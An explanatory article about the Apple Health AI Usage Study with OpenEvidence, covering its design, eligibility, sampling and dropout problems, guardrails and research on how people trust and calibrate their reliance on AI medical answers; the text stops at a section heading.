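# The Apple Health AI Usage Study: how it works and what it asks

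## What the study is and why it was started

The Apple Health AI Usage Study is a study of how people in the United States use an AI chatbot to ask about their health. Apple opened it on 15 November 2026 with OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI search tool for doctors. The companies presented it that day at HLTH, a health-industry conference in Las Vegas, according to Parduhn's *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (2026).

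Participants get an iPhone app that answers health questions in plain language and links each answer to the medical literature behind it. They can rate the answers and fill in surveys. Apple can enroll up to 200,000 participants. The researchers want to know whether people trust the answers, understand them and act on them. There are no results yet.

The Apple Health AI Usage Study is separate from the similarly named Apple Health Study, an earlier project that Apple (2025) offers through its Research app.

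### How the app arrives at an answer

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on a large amount of text and answers questions asked in ordinary language. By default, an LLM answers from its training, and the reader can't easily tell where a given sentence came from. For a grounded answer, the system first retrieves medical sources relevant to the question. The model then writes a reply based on those sources, with links so the reader can check it. The answer can still be wrong, since the model may misread a good source or pick the wrong one.

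OpenEvidence provides the underlying clinical AI, as Landi reported in *HLTH26* (2026). Apple says it uses its own technology to turn the research into easy-to-understand answers, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). A medical paper's meaning could therefore be distorted when the AI condenses it and again when Apple's software rewords the result for a lay reader. Apple did not explain the rewording step in its press release.

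HealthKit data are the health measurements and records stored on an iPhone, such as resting heart rate, activity, sleep or lab results. An app can read them only with the owner's permission, and participants can choose not to share them. Sharing them is meant to make answers more personal. In ABC News' example, someone who asks how to improve their resting heart rate could get advice that reflects their own measurements instead of general recommendations.

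### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, is little known outside medicine. Daniel Nadler founded it in 2022, and two-thirds of US doctors now use it, according to the Swedish journalist Johannes Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026). Stenlund put its valuation at 15 billion dollars and reported growing doubts about the technology's reliability when doctors use it to decide on treatment. OpenEvidence (2026) has advertised a finding from a Stanford-Harvard study that physicians chose its tool over all other AI chatbots combined, though this is the company's summary of other people's research.

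The service generates its answers from established medical sources. Apple's examples are the general science journal *Nature* and two medical journals, *JAMA* (published by the American Medical Association) and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. ABC News described the tool as "trained on" medical journals, some of which other AI platforms may not have. This differs slightly from Apple's claim, because training on a journal means learning from its text, whereas the study app depends on retrieving articles so that it can show the reader which ones it used.

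Only health professionals have full access to OpenEvidence, probably in large part because it answers in the language they are used to. A cardiologist can tell from a dense summary of a drug trial that it excluded patients like the one in the waiting room, which most patients couldn't do. The study therefore gives the public a version of what OpenEvidence otherwise reserves for clinicians.

Doctors don't seem to pay for OpenEvidence. The three models it released in September 2026 are free to US clinicians, as Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026). Revenue therefore has to come from someone else, and for a free medical service that is usually advertisers who want to reach doctors. Investors are also willing to fund the company. In July it had considered raising $200 million at a $20 billion valuation, but was unlikely to go ahead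 because new shares would dilute the existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026). Apple disclosed no financial terms for the collaboration.

In October, shortly before the launch, OpenEvidence also settled with Doximity, another health AI company. The settlement ended two lawsuits that involved claims of corporate espionage and allegations of harassment (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

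### The research questions

Apple put four topics at the top of its announcement and added two more further down:

- What drives people's trust in an answer.
- How good the answers are. Apple concedes that consumer health tools running on LLMs sometimes give incomplete or unclear responses.
- Comprehension, meaning whether a person has correctly understood an answer, as opposed to liking it or believing it.
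- Whether the answers change everyday health actions.
- Whether HealthKit data make answers more relevant and easier to understand.
- Whether the app can help people prepare for appointments with their own doctors.

These are topics rather than hypotheses. Apple did not say in the announcement how it will measure any of them, or what result it would consider bad. Studying trust, especially, could serve two purposes. A company planning a product would want to know how to increase trust. John Brownstein, a Harvard professor and ABC News contributor, told the network that researchers need to learn whether people trust answers "appropriately", which would sometimes mean trusting them less.

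The Apple Health AI Usage Study puts much more weight on the person reading the answer than most tests of medical AI, which check only whether the answer is correct. As ICT&health's *Apple and OpenEvidence study AI's role in personal health* (2026) pointed out, this matters because people can misunderstand an accurate answer or take it as firmer advice than the evidence supports. An Oxford study from February 2026, cited by ABC News, gives some reason to think that errors arise when people interpret the answers. Chatbots identified the medical condition in nearly 95% of test cases, while ordinary users reached the right answer less than 35% of the time.

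### How many people already ask

Many American adults already use AI chatbots for health. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 34% said they ever use one for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Speed was the most common reason (28%), followed by finding out what is causing symptoms (25%). One in five wanted help with lab results, and 15% used a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, and rises with income, from 28% in the lower tier to 48% in the upper.

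ABC News cited Pew as finding that 35% of adults, and about half of those under 30, use AI chatbots. That can't be right as worded, because the nearest Pew numbers, the 34% and 44% above, cover only health use, and general use is higher. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 42% used chatbots to search for information and 20% used them for medical advice, as Good Morning America reported. That report described the figures as shares of chatbot users, but the chart in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows shares of all US adults. The 20% from February and the 34% from June don't show a jump in health use, because the first is for one item on a list of uses and the second includes anyone who picked any of eight reasons.

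"Ever" also counts people who have tried it only once. KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), from a US health policy organization, found that 29% of adults used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Compared with Pew's 34%, that would mean nearly everyone who has tried it uses it regularly, which seems a bit high; differences in wording probably explain some of it. An earlier Pew survey, from autumn 2025, found far fewer regular users. Just over 20% turned to chatbots for health questions at least sometimes and 7% did so often, while 85% got health information from their providers at least sometimes, according to Healthcare Dive. It is clearer that use is rising than how common it is. A Rock Health survey of about 8,000 adults in December 2025 found that 32% had used a chatbot for health information, double the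 year before, as EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reported.

People seem to like the health information they get from chatbots. In Pew's June survey, 47% of chatbot health users called it extremely or very helpful, and only 5% said it was of little or no help. But in the autumn 2025 survey, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate. The questions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, people apparently find answers helpful without being sure they are correct. Surveys can't show whether the answers people doubt are the wrong ones.

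Technopolis News' launch coverage, *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026), reports that OpenAI's users submit over 300 million health-related queries a week. The 300 million appears to be OpenAI's count of people who ask, not of questions, and one person can ask many questions. Either way, the figure covers only one company's product and can't be converted into a share of American adults.

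### Rival products and Apple's plans

OpenAI has been responding to this demand for most of the year. It announced a dedicated health section of its chatbot on 7 January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and began rolling it out to US users aged 18 and over on 23 July. Those users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The launch came a day after a lawsuit sought to block it, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Technopolis News noted that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, also has health features.

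An iPhone owner can already have a chatbot look at their sleep and heart rate using Apple's own health data. "Research first" therefore means that Apple is holding back only its own version while it studies a habit that other companies' products have already spread.

Apple has not said whether the research will lead to AI answers in its Health app or in Siri, its voice assistant, according to Technopolis News. It does say that it wants the findings to inform the design of health AI "for Apple and the industry", and Parduhn reported that Apple could use them in product development. Rumors of a larger service predate the study. iDrop News' *Is Apple Building an AI Doctor?* described months of reports about an AI health service and years of analysts' speculation about a subscription called "Apple Health+". Apple mentioned neither a health coach nor a subscription when it launched the study,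 so linking the two is natural but speculative.

### The case for studying first

Sumbul Desai, the physician who runs Health and Fitness at Apple, explained the study in the company's press release by saying that "responsible innovation starts with scientific rigor and clinical grounding". She argued that health is personal and that a dedicated study is the most thoughtful way to learn how people engage with health AI in everyday life. She also told ABC News that clear, medically grounded information can help people prepare for appointments. Her argument is reasonable, but a company that was simply late to health AI would make it too. Both explanations could be true, and Apple has published nothing that would help tell them apart.

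Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, made a more specific case in the same release. Patients and clinicians are both turning to AI, he said, but "the tools they use are being built and tested in separate worlds". He expects that if both used versions of the same trustworthy tool, patients would arrive prepared and conversations would improve. This would explain why Apple built a consumer app on a doctors' tool. His prediction depends on doctors as much as patients, because even a well-prepared patient needs a doctor with time to read what they bring.

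The public is less hopeful. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that about half of US adults think AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. The survey asked about AI in healthcare generally, including its use by doctors, so the answers don't bear directly on a patient who reads up before a visit. They also measure expectations, not outcomes. Roughly three in ten did think AI could improve access to healthcare, so the pessimism concerns the relationship that Wachter expects to benefit rather than the technology as a whole.

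## Who can join and what participants do

Participants have to be at least 21, live in the United States and own an iPhone that can run Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into newer Apple devices. Apple specifies an iPhone 15 Pro or later with iOS 26 or later. The standard iPhone 15 can't run Apple Intelligence, so Technopolis News was wrong to report that it would qualify.

The phone requirement is slightly odd because the study app doesn't integrate with Siri or Apple Intelligence, according to Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026), which cites The Verge. Apple says the iPhone processes each question and removes identifying details before OpenEvidence receives it. Software that does this may need the newer phones' chips and memory, but Apple hasn't given a reason for the requirement.

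### Who can't join

People with Android phones or older iPhones can't take part. Every iPhone released since September 2024 qualifies, so fewer people will have an iPhone that is too old each year. Those who do still include many people who keep a phone for five years or buy one second-hand, and they probably have less money on average than those who qualify. In Pew's June survey, people with higher incomes were more likely to use chatbots for health. Participants will therefore probably look more like the people who already ask chatbots about their health than like the country as a whole.

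These gaps in the sample may not matter much for describing how current users behave, but they matter a lot for estimating how well Americans in general would understand the answers, because the people missing may also be the ones who find medical text hardest. Researchers can correct for part of this. For example, if the study attracts too many university graduates, they can give more weight to everyone else's replies. But this weighting assumes that a non-graduate who owns a recent iPhone and volunteers for an Apple study would reply like one who has an Android phone and no interest in volunteering.

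The age limit is higher than in the separate Apple Health Study, which accepts people from 18, according to TrialX's recruitment listing, *Apple Health Study*. OpenAI's health feature is also open from 18. The limit may be 21 because the age of legal adulthood varies by state and is 21 in Mississippi, so one limit would work everywhere. In its Research app, Apple instead tells people to meet the minimum age for their own state. The higher limit is a particular drawback for this topic because it excludes the youngest adults, and adults under 30 use chatbots for health more than any other age group.

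Apple also expects people who join studies through the Research app to be comfortable with written and spoken English, though it listed no language requirement when it announced the AI study. If the study app works only in English, the study will reveal little about people who have to read medical advice in their second language.

Eligible people who distrust Apple or AI are unlikely to download an AI health app from Apple, so measured trust would be too high from the first day. This bias is harder to correct than a shortage of Android users because nobody keeps statistics on how the people who ignored the invitation feel.

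### Enrolling

The study has its own app, which people download from the App Store. Downloading it doesn't enroll them. They can read about the study before deciding whether to join.

People who decide to join give informed consent. They also provide demographic details, including their age and education, according to Inquisitr. Researchers can use these details to check whether, for example, people who left school early misunderstand more answers.

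Sharing HealthKit data is optional, and Apple says participants also control whether to share their survey responses. This is good for participants but makes the research harder, because far fewer people might supply any particular kind of data than enroll in the study.

### Asking a question

A hypothetical 50-year-old woman with a resting heart rate of 78 beats per minute wants to lower it. She can type her question or dictate it with the iPhone's keyboard. She may also be able to choose a question the app suggests, since the launch picture in GadgetBond's *Apple launches Health AI Study with OpenEvidence* (2026) includes a screen of suggested health questions.

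The reply uses everyday language. A sensible one would explain that regular aerobic exercise usually lowers resting heart rate over weeks or months, that stress and poor sleep can raise it, and that 78 is within the normal range for adults. The reply links to the peer-reviewed articles behind it, so she could check whether the exercise trials included women of her age. Most people probably won't do this, but a doctor or researcher could also use the links to check the answer later.

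If she has shared her HealthKit data, the answer can use her own readings. The same launch picture shows an AI-generated summary of personal health metrics. The app might show that her heart rate rose in the spring, when she also became less active. Using personal readings can also introduce new errors, such as treating a few bad nights as a trend.

The participant can then rate the answer on criteria that include accuracy and relevance, and add a comment. She can judge relevance well, but her accuracy rating mostly reflects how accurate the answer seems to her, which is closer to a measure of trust.

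Two features of this routine could distort the results. Rating is optional, and people tend to rate things when they are pleased or annoyed, so the unrated answers may include a lot of mediocre ones. If many participants tap a suggested question instead of typing their own, the app could also look better than it is, because Apple chose those questions and a company would naturally choose ones its app handles well. People's own questions are often vaguer and omit relevant facts. The researchers could deal with this by analyzing typed and suggested questions separately.

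Participants may also use the app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Apple has said it will explore how health AI could help with this but hasn't described a specific feature. In the heart-rate example, the app could produce a short list of questions for the doctor or a summary of the last three months' readings. Apple hasn't announced any connection between the study app and the version of OpenEvidence that doctors use, so the patient would presumably have to bring the information herself.

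### Guardrails

A guardrail is a check that detects certain concerning questions and points the person to a clinician or other help. If the woman in the example added that she had chest pain and felt faint, the app should tell her to get medical help instead of giving her exercise tips. Technopolis News reported that the app directs users to "specific providers", but Apple says only that it may suggest following up with a provider or other resources.

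Apple hasn't published a list of the questions that trigger a guardrail, or any error rates. It describes the guardrails as detecting concerning questions. Taken literally, this means they would miss an alarming reading in someone's shared data if the person asked a harmless question, though Apple may well have covered that case without mentioning it. There is no live medical monitoring, so participants can't count on a person noticing if something is wrong.

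Even a good guardrail will make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 200,000 people each ask one question a week for a year, and one in 200 questions is concerning. That makes 10.4 million questions, 52,000 of them concerning. A guardrail that misses 1% of the concerning questions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would miss 520 and raise about 103,000 false alarms, or two for every correct warning. These rates are made up, but any check for something rare has this problem. Making the guardrail more sensitive reduces the misses but adds false alarms, and people who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

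### How long it lasts and how often people fill in surveys

Apple did not give the study's length or survey schedule in its announcement, and press reports are inconsistent. Technopolis News reported a study of more than 12 months with monthly surveys. ABC News called the surveys "occasional". AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust AI* (2026) described the project as year-long.

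The reports on the study's length may be compatible. Each person could take part for a year, while the study as a whole runs longer because people join at different times. If the whole study lasted only a year, someone who enrolled in month six would contribute six months of data.

The difference between monthly and occasional surveys matters more. With monthly surveys, researchers could see roughly when people's trust changed and compare the change with the answers those people had just received. They could also see when people stopped replying. With surveys only at the start and end, researchers might learn that trust had fallen, for instance, but they would have to guess why. But twelve surveys are a lot to ask of someone who only wanted to know about their heart rate, and may drive more people away.

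### What a large sample can fix

A sample of 200,000 is enormous by the standards of survey research. Its main benefit is that it makes sampling error very small. Sampling error is the difference between a sample and the population it comes from that arises purely by chance. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of people who give a certain reply and *n* is the number of replies. If half of 200,000 people say they trust the app, the margin is about 0.2 percentage points. With 10,000 replies it is about 1 point. For most purposes the difference between the two is unimportant, because hardly any decision depends on whether 50% or 51% of people trust an app.

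The large sample is more useful for studying small groups and rare events. If one participant in 200 has a particular heart condition, a sample of 200,000 would include about 1,000 people with it, and the margin of error for that group would be about 3 points. A sample of 10,000 would include only about 50, with a margin of about 14 points. If one person in 1,000 put off seeing a doctor because of a reassuring answer, there would be about 200 such cases in the full sample but only about ten in the smaller one, too few to find out what kinds of answers cause the problem.

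The formula assumes a random sample. It doesn't cover errors that come from who joins and who stays.

### Dropout

Suppose 200,000 people enroll and half of them trust the app. By the end of the study, 20% of those who trusted it are still replying to surveys, compared with 10% of the rest. The final survey would then include 20,000 people who trust the app and 10,000 who don't, so trust would seem to have risen from 50% to 67% even though nobody had changed their mind. The margin of error for 30,000 replies is only about half a point, which would make this wrong result look very precise.

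A larger sample wouldn't change the 67%, because it depends on the ratio between the two retention rates. Keeping more participants wouldn't change it either if the ratio stayed the same. Retention rates of 80% and 40%, for example, also give 67%. But high overall retention does limit the error. If 90% of all participants stay, the largest overestimate is 56%, which occurs when everyone who trusts the app stays and 80% of the others do.

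Researchers can correct much of this if they ask about trust at the start. In the example, they would know that each remaining person who trusted the app represents five who enrolled, and each who didn't represents ten. Weighting the replies accordingly would bring the estimate back to 50%. Following the same people over time would also show that none of the 30,000 had changed their view.

Neither method works if people leave because of something that happened during the study. A participant might trust the app in January, get a bad answer in March and delete it the same evening. The researchers would count her as trusting, based on her January survey, and replace her with someone who never got a bad answer. Low ratings just before people leave would be a useful warning sign, if people rate the answer before they delete the app.

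Apple has recruited this way before, for the Apple Heart Study, which tested whether the Apple Watch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that increases the risk of stroke. Apple built the study with ResearchKit, its software for running medical studies through iPhone apps, and has called the study the largest of its kind. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez et al., 2019) reported that about 419,000 people enrolled in eight months, more than twice the maximum for the AI study.

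Far fewer people completed the later steps. The watch notified 2,161 participants of an irregular pulse, and 945 of them had a first video visit with a study doctor. The researchers sent 658 people a patch that records the heart's electrical activity, and 450 returned one with usable data, or 21% of those notified. Some of the drop was intentional, because the doctors excluded people who needed urgent care or had already been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Of the 450, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing the patch. The share among the other 1,711 could have been higher or lower, depending on why they didn't provide a usable recording.

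Filling in a survey on a phone takes less effort than wearing a patch and mailing it back, so the AI study should lose fewer people at each step, though it may have more steps. If one in ten of the remaining participants stops replying each month, about 56,000 of 200,000 will be left after a year. That is plenty to keep the margin of error small, but the results could still be skewed if the people who dropped out differ from those who stayed.

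### Is there a comparison group?

Apple calls the project a "virtual research study", a term that doesn't specify its design. Its announcement mentioned neither random assignment nor a comparison group. If the study has neither, it is a single-arm study, in which everyone gets the same thing and researchers record what happens. The omission is only weak evidence of this, because companies rarely describe a full research design in a press release. Participants would normally learn about random assignment from the consent form, and an entry in a public trial registry would include the study type.

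The earlier Apple Health Study has a registry entry. Veeva's *Apple Health Study* page, which gives the registry details, lists the study as observational, meaning that researchers collect data without assigning people a treatment or tool. That label would fit the AI study less well, since Apple gives participants the tool whose effects it wants to learn about.

Apple could still answer many of its questions with a single-arm study. It could learn what people ask, which answers they rate badly, whether older participants open the links more often and how many people say they saw a doctor afterwards. This may be most of what a company needs to improve an app.

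The study would be much weaker at showing whether the app causes any change. People often look up health information when they are worried, and many worries pass without help. If participants feel better informed and less anxious after a month, some of them would have felt that way without the app. Similarly, those who use the app before seeing a doctor may feel better prepared than those who don't, but they may also be people who always prepare for appointments.

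Apple wants to know how sharing HealthKit data affects relevance and understanding. Comparing people who share their data with people who don't may not isolate that effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose that sharers rate 80% of their answers as relevant and the others 70%. The personal data could explain the difference, but sharers may also trust Apple more, or have a chronic illness and ask more precise questions, and either could raise their ratings.

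Random assignment would remove this problem with little extra effort. The app could use personal data to answer a randomly chosen half of the people who have agreed to share it, and give the other half general answers. The two groups would be alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in ratings would be due to the use of personal data. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2 points, so the study could detect fairly small effects with a fraction of its participants. The researchers could test shorter answers or more prominent links in the same way. They would still have to watch for dropout, because the people most annoyed by a version could quit, which would raise its average rating.

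Tests of this kind compare one version of the app with another, so they can't show whether using the app is better than searching the web or calling a nurse. For that, Apple would need a group without the app, such as people who agree to wait three months for access and fill in the same surveys in the meantime. Many of them would probably use ChatGPT while they waited, but the comparison would still be realistic because many participants would do the same if the study didn't exist.

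## What makes people trust an answer

Apple lists trust first among its topics, but it published no survey questions or trust scale when it announced the study. The only instruments it has described are optional answer ratings and surveys.

Records of how people use the app may be a third source of information. Apple says in its general privacy policy for study apps that it may use technical data to determine "general usage of the Apps". This could include how often someone comes back or whether they open a link, but Apple hasn't said what it records in this study.

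People often use "trust" to mean any of three things: saying they trust an answer, acting on it, or trusting it only when it is right. A person can easily do one without the others. For example, a man might say in a survey that he doesn't trust chatbots and still stop taking a pill because one advised it.

### Saying you trust an answer

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask, but the result depends on which replies researchers count as trust. *56% want health AI, only 28% trust it*, a survey by the consultancy Recon Analytics, found that 7% completely trusted AI for health information, 21% mostly trusted it and 46% somewhat trusted it. The 28% in the title excludes the "somewhat" group, which would raise the figure to 74%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did include the middle of its scale when it reported that 63% find AI-generated results "somewhat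 or very reliable". If Apple announces that most participants trust the app, readers will need to see the question and the possible replies to interpret that result.

Some people also trust almost every source of health information. People who use AI for health tend to get health information from a wider range of places, according to *The tortoise and the hare of care*, a report on a consumer survey by the digital health firm Rock Health. A participant who rates her trust in the app at eight out of ten might give the same score to her doctor, a website and her sister. Apple could check this by asking about other sources when people enroll.

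Ratings of single answers are more useful than general questions about AI because researchers can compare how people rate good and bad answers, although these ratings still measure only what people say.

Usage is a poor substitute for asking people whether they trust a tool. OpenEvidence has said that clinicians consult its tool every day "because they trust what they find there", but they may also use it because it is free and fast. Among the 1,668 people in the consultancy's survey who were interested in connecting their health apps to AI, only 38% trusted AI for health information, so many of them apparently want to use something they have doubts about.

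### Acting on an answer

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for a judgment before and after they receive it. They can then calculate how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a man with a sore knee plans to wait four weeks before seeing a doctor. The app suggests one week, and he settles on two. The weight is (2 − 4) / (1 − 4), or about 0.67, meaning he moved two-thirds of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored it, and 1 that he adopted it fully. To use this method, the study app would have to ask him about his plans before it answered, which Apple hasn't said it will do and which would annoy people if it happened every time.

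Surveys usually ask people afterwards what they did, and the replies can be hard to interpret. Health Populi's *Consumer adoption of AI for health and self care* (2026) lists what people in Rock Health's survey did after using AI for health. The most common follow-up was searching for more information (42%), and 40% consulted a provider. Someone who consults a doctor may be following the chatbot's advice, or may doubt it and want a second opinion. Adjusting medications, which 18% did, is a clearer sign of trust, though some of these people may have asked a pharmacist first.

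West Health, a nonprofit healthcare organization, asked more directly about AI's influence. Of recent AI health users, 14% said that because of what the AI told them, they hadn't seen a provider they otherwise would have seen. West Health estimates that this represents roughly 14 million Americans. That would require about 100 million recent users, more than a third of US adults. KFF's figure for monthly use is only 29%, so the estimate may be too high. Even an exact count wouldn't show how much harm this did, because some of these people were right to skip the visit, while others had what Brownstein, speaking to ABC News, called "false reassurance".

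### Trusting an answer only when it is right

Trust is calibrated when it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Suppose an app gives three people the same 100 answers, 90 of them right. Ann accepts all 100. Ben accepts 85 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Cal also accepts 87, but chooses them at random, so his figures are averages. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

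| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 90 | 90 | 85 | 78.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | 10 | 2 | 8.7 |
| All answers accepted | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Good decisions | 90 | 93 | 79.6 |

Ann shows the most trust, but Ben's trust is better calibrated. He accepts 94% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, a gap of 74 points. The gap is zero for Ann and Cal because they accept right and wrong answers at the same rate.

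If Apple knew only how many answers each person accepted, it couldn't tell Ben from Cal. It also needs an independent judgment of each answer, for example from doctors who haven't seen the participants' ratings. The participants' own accuracy ratings can't replace this, because Ann thinks all 100 answers are accurate, so her ratings would never show that she had trusted a wrong one.

Doctors could grade a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 10% of answers are wrong, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 500 wrong ones, enough to estimate within about 4 percentage points how often people accept wrong answers. If only 1% are wrong, the same precision would take 50,000 graded answers, so calibration becomes harder to measure as an app improves.

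It may also become less important. If 99 of the 100 answers were right, Ann would make 99 good decisions. Ben would make only about 94 if he accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, because he would reject more right answers than wrong ones. But the two mistakes aren't equally bad. Dismissing good advice about sleep does little damage, while wrongly believing that chest pain is harmless can be fatal. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, Ben still does better than Ann.

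In its public statements, Apple doesn't distinguish between Ann's kind of trust and Ben's. Desai told ABC News that good information can leave patients feeling "more prepared, informed, and confident". Ann would probably be the most confident of the three.

### Can people tell good answers from bad ones?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn, Sarabu and colleagues tested this in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They had 300 people without medical training evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had written the others. Physicians had already sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy groups.

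Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. Some of the inaccurate AI advice was potentially harmful or would have led participants to seek care they didn't need, but they were about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice as the doctors' advice.

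This is much closer to Ann's behavior than to Ben's. The researchers could see this only because physicians had graded the answers separately. From the ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that people were happy with all the answers.

GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models, which make fewer medical mistakes. The mistakes that remain may be no easier to spot, because newer models also write more fluently. A bigger limitation is that participants judged answers to other people's questions. Someone who asks about her own health may notice that an answer ignores a drug she takes. She also has more reason to read carefully, although if she is worried she may be quick to believe good news.

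The participants often didn't know who had written an answer, whereas everyone in Apple's study knows that the answers come from AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) studied the effect of knowing this in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Across two experiments, they showed 2,280 people the same medical advice but attributed it to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People who thought AI was involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

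People seem to like AI's answers but dislike the idea that AI wrote them. In the study app, these effects may partly cancel out. Neither effect alone makes trust better calibrated, since general suspicion of AI also lowers trust in correct answers.

### Citations

OpenEvidence says clinicians trust it because every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature". Apple applies the same idea for the public by linking each answer to its sources. A link can improve trust in two ways. Readers can open it and check the claim. An honest system may also show good links mainly when its answers are good, in which case the links are evidence of a good answer even to readers who never open them.

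Most people probably won't open the sources an answer cites. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) and found that they clicked a link inside the AI summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many Google searches are trivial, so people with a health worry may click more often. But they would often land on a technical article, and many medical journals charge for the full text. A reader who sees only the abstract may be able to confirm that the article is about the right drug, but not that the answer described its results correctly.

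Citations seem to raise trust even if people don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani, Joyce and colleagues had participants ask a commercial chatbot questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

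Li and Aral found the same pattern in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomized experiment with a nationally representative US sample. Links and citations increased trust in AI search results, even when they were incorrect or made up. Neither experiment was limited to health, but readers are probably no better at spotting an irrelevant source in cardiology than in subjects they know more about.

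In an experiment with a more encouraging result, Kim, Wortman Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from an LLM. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the LLM provided sources. Explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. The result may differ from those of the other experiments because these participants had to work out the correct answer, which gave them a reason to look at the sources, while people who only rate their trust in an answer can do so after seeing that it has a link.

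Participants in Apple's study will probably do some of both. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a drug has a much stronger reason to check than someone asking about bedtime. If Apple records clicks, it could find out whether people open more links when the stakes are high. Even if they opened a link for only 1% of answers, the 10.4 million questions a year in the earlier example would produce about 100,000 cases.

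OpenEvidence recently added another feature that could affect trust, EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the published research behind each answer. It uses a framework that the World Health Organization also uses. The company says it grades "the Evidence, Not the Answers". A doctor may understand this distinction, but a patient could easily think a high grade for a trial also applies to the app's summary of it. Apple didn't mention the feature when it announced the study.

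A randomized test of more prominent links would be most useful if doctors also graded the answers. The links would help if they widened the gap between people's trust in right answers and in wrong ones. If they raised trust equally in both, they would only be making answers look more credible. Apple couldn't ethically attach random sources to answers about participants' real health problems, but it could do so with made-up cases and tell people afterwards. Whether the app's own links support its claims is part of answer quality.

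### Stating uncertainty

An app could also tell people when to be careful. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested this with 404 people in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). Participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

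When Li and Aral highlighted how confident the AI was in its statements, people became less willing to trust and share the information, whether that confidence was high or low. The highlighting may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong. Lowering trust in confident answers is counterproductive if those answers are usually right.

The wording therefore seems to matter a lot, but an expression of doubt helps only if the system uses it more often when its answer is wrong. If it appeared on every answer, people would soon learn to skip it, as they do with most disclaimers. In its own disclaimer, Apple tells participants to consult a clinician to address health concerns or "verify medical information". That is sensible advice, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help them tell which ones to doubt.

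### The Apple name

People may trust an answer partly because it comes from Apple. There is no direct evidence of this for health advice, but an older experiment on search engines found a large brand effect. In *The Effect of Brand Awareness on the Evaluation of Search Engine Results* (2007), Jansen, Zhang and Zhang showed 32 people identical search results under four different brands. The average relevance rating was 25% higher for the best-rated brand than for the worst. The exact figure is uncertain with so few participants, but the quality of the results can't explain the difference because the results were the same.

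The study app can't easily avoid this problem. Participants know whose study they joined, so hiding the logo on the answer screen would achieve little. They may also be polite when Apple asks them to rate its own product. Others may expect more from Apple and mark it down for an answer they would accept from a smaller company.

A separate experiment would work better. Researchers could recruit people who aren't in the study and show them the same answers, randomly labeled as coming from Apple, OpenEvidence or an unnamed app. They could vary the cited journal independently, because *The New England Journal of Medicine* is a brand too. Half the answers should be wrong, to show whether the name affects trust in correct answers, wrong answers or both.

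Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from the unnamed app, and 90% and 50% when they see Apple's name. The name would have raised trust by 10 percentage points without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether this is bad depends on how often the app is right. If 90 of its 100 answers are right, Apple's name would lead people to accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. If only half are right, they would accept five more of each.

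## How good the answers are

A link shows only where an answer is supposed to come from. The answer's quality depends on steps the reader doesn't see, and published evaluations of OpenEvidence differ sharply on how well it performs those steps.

### From question to answer

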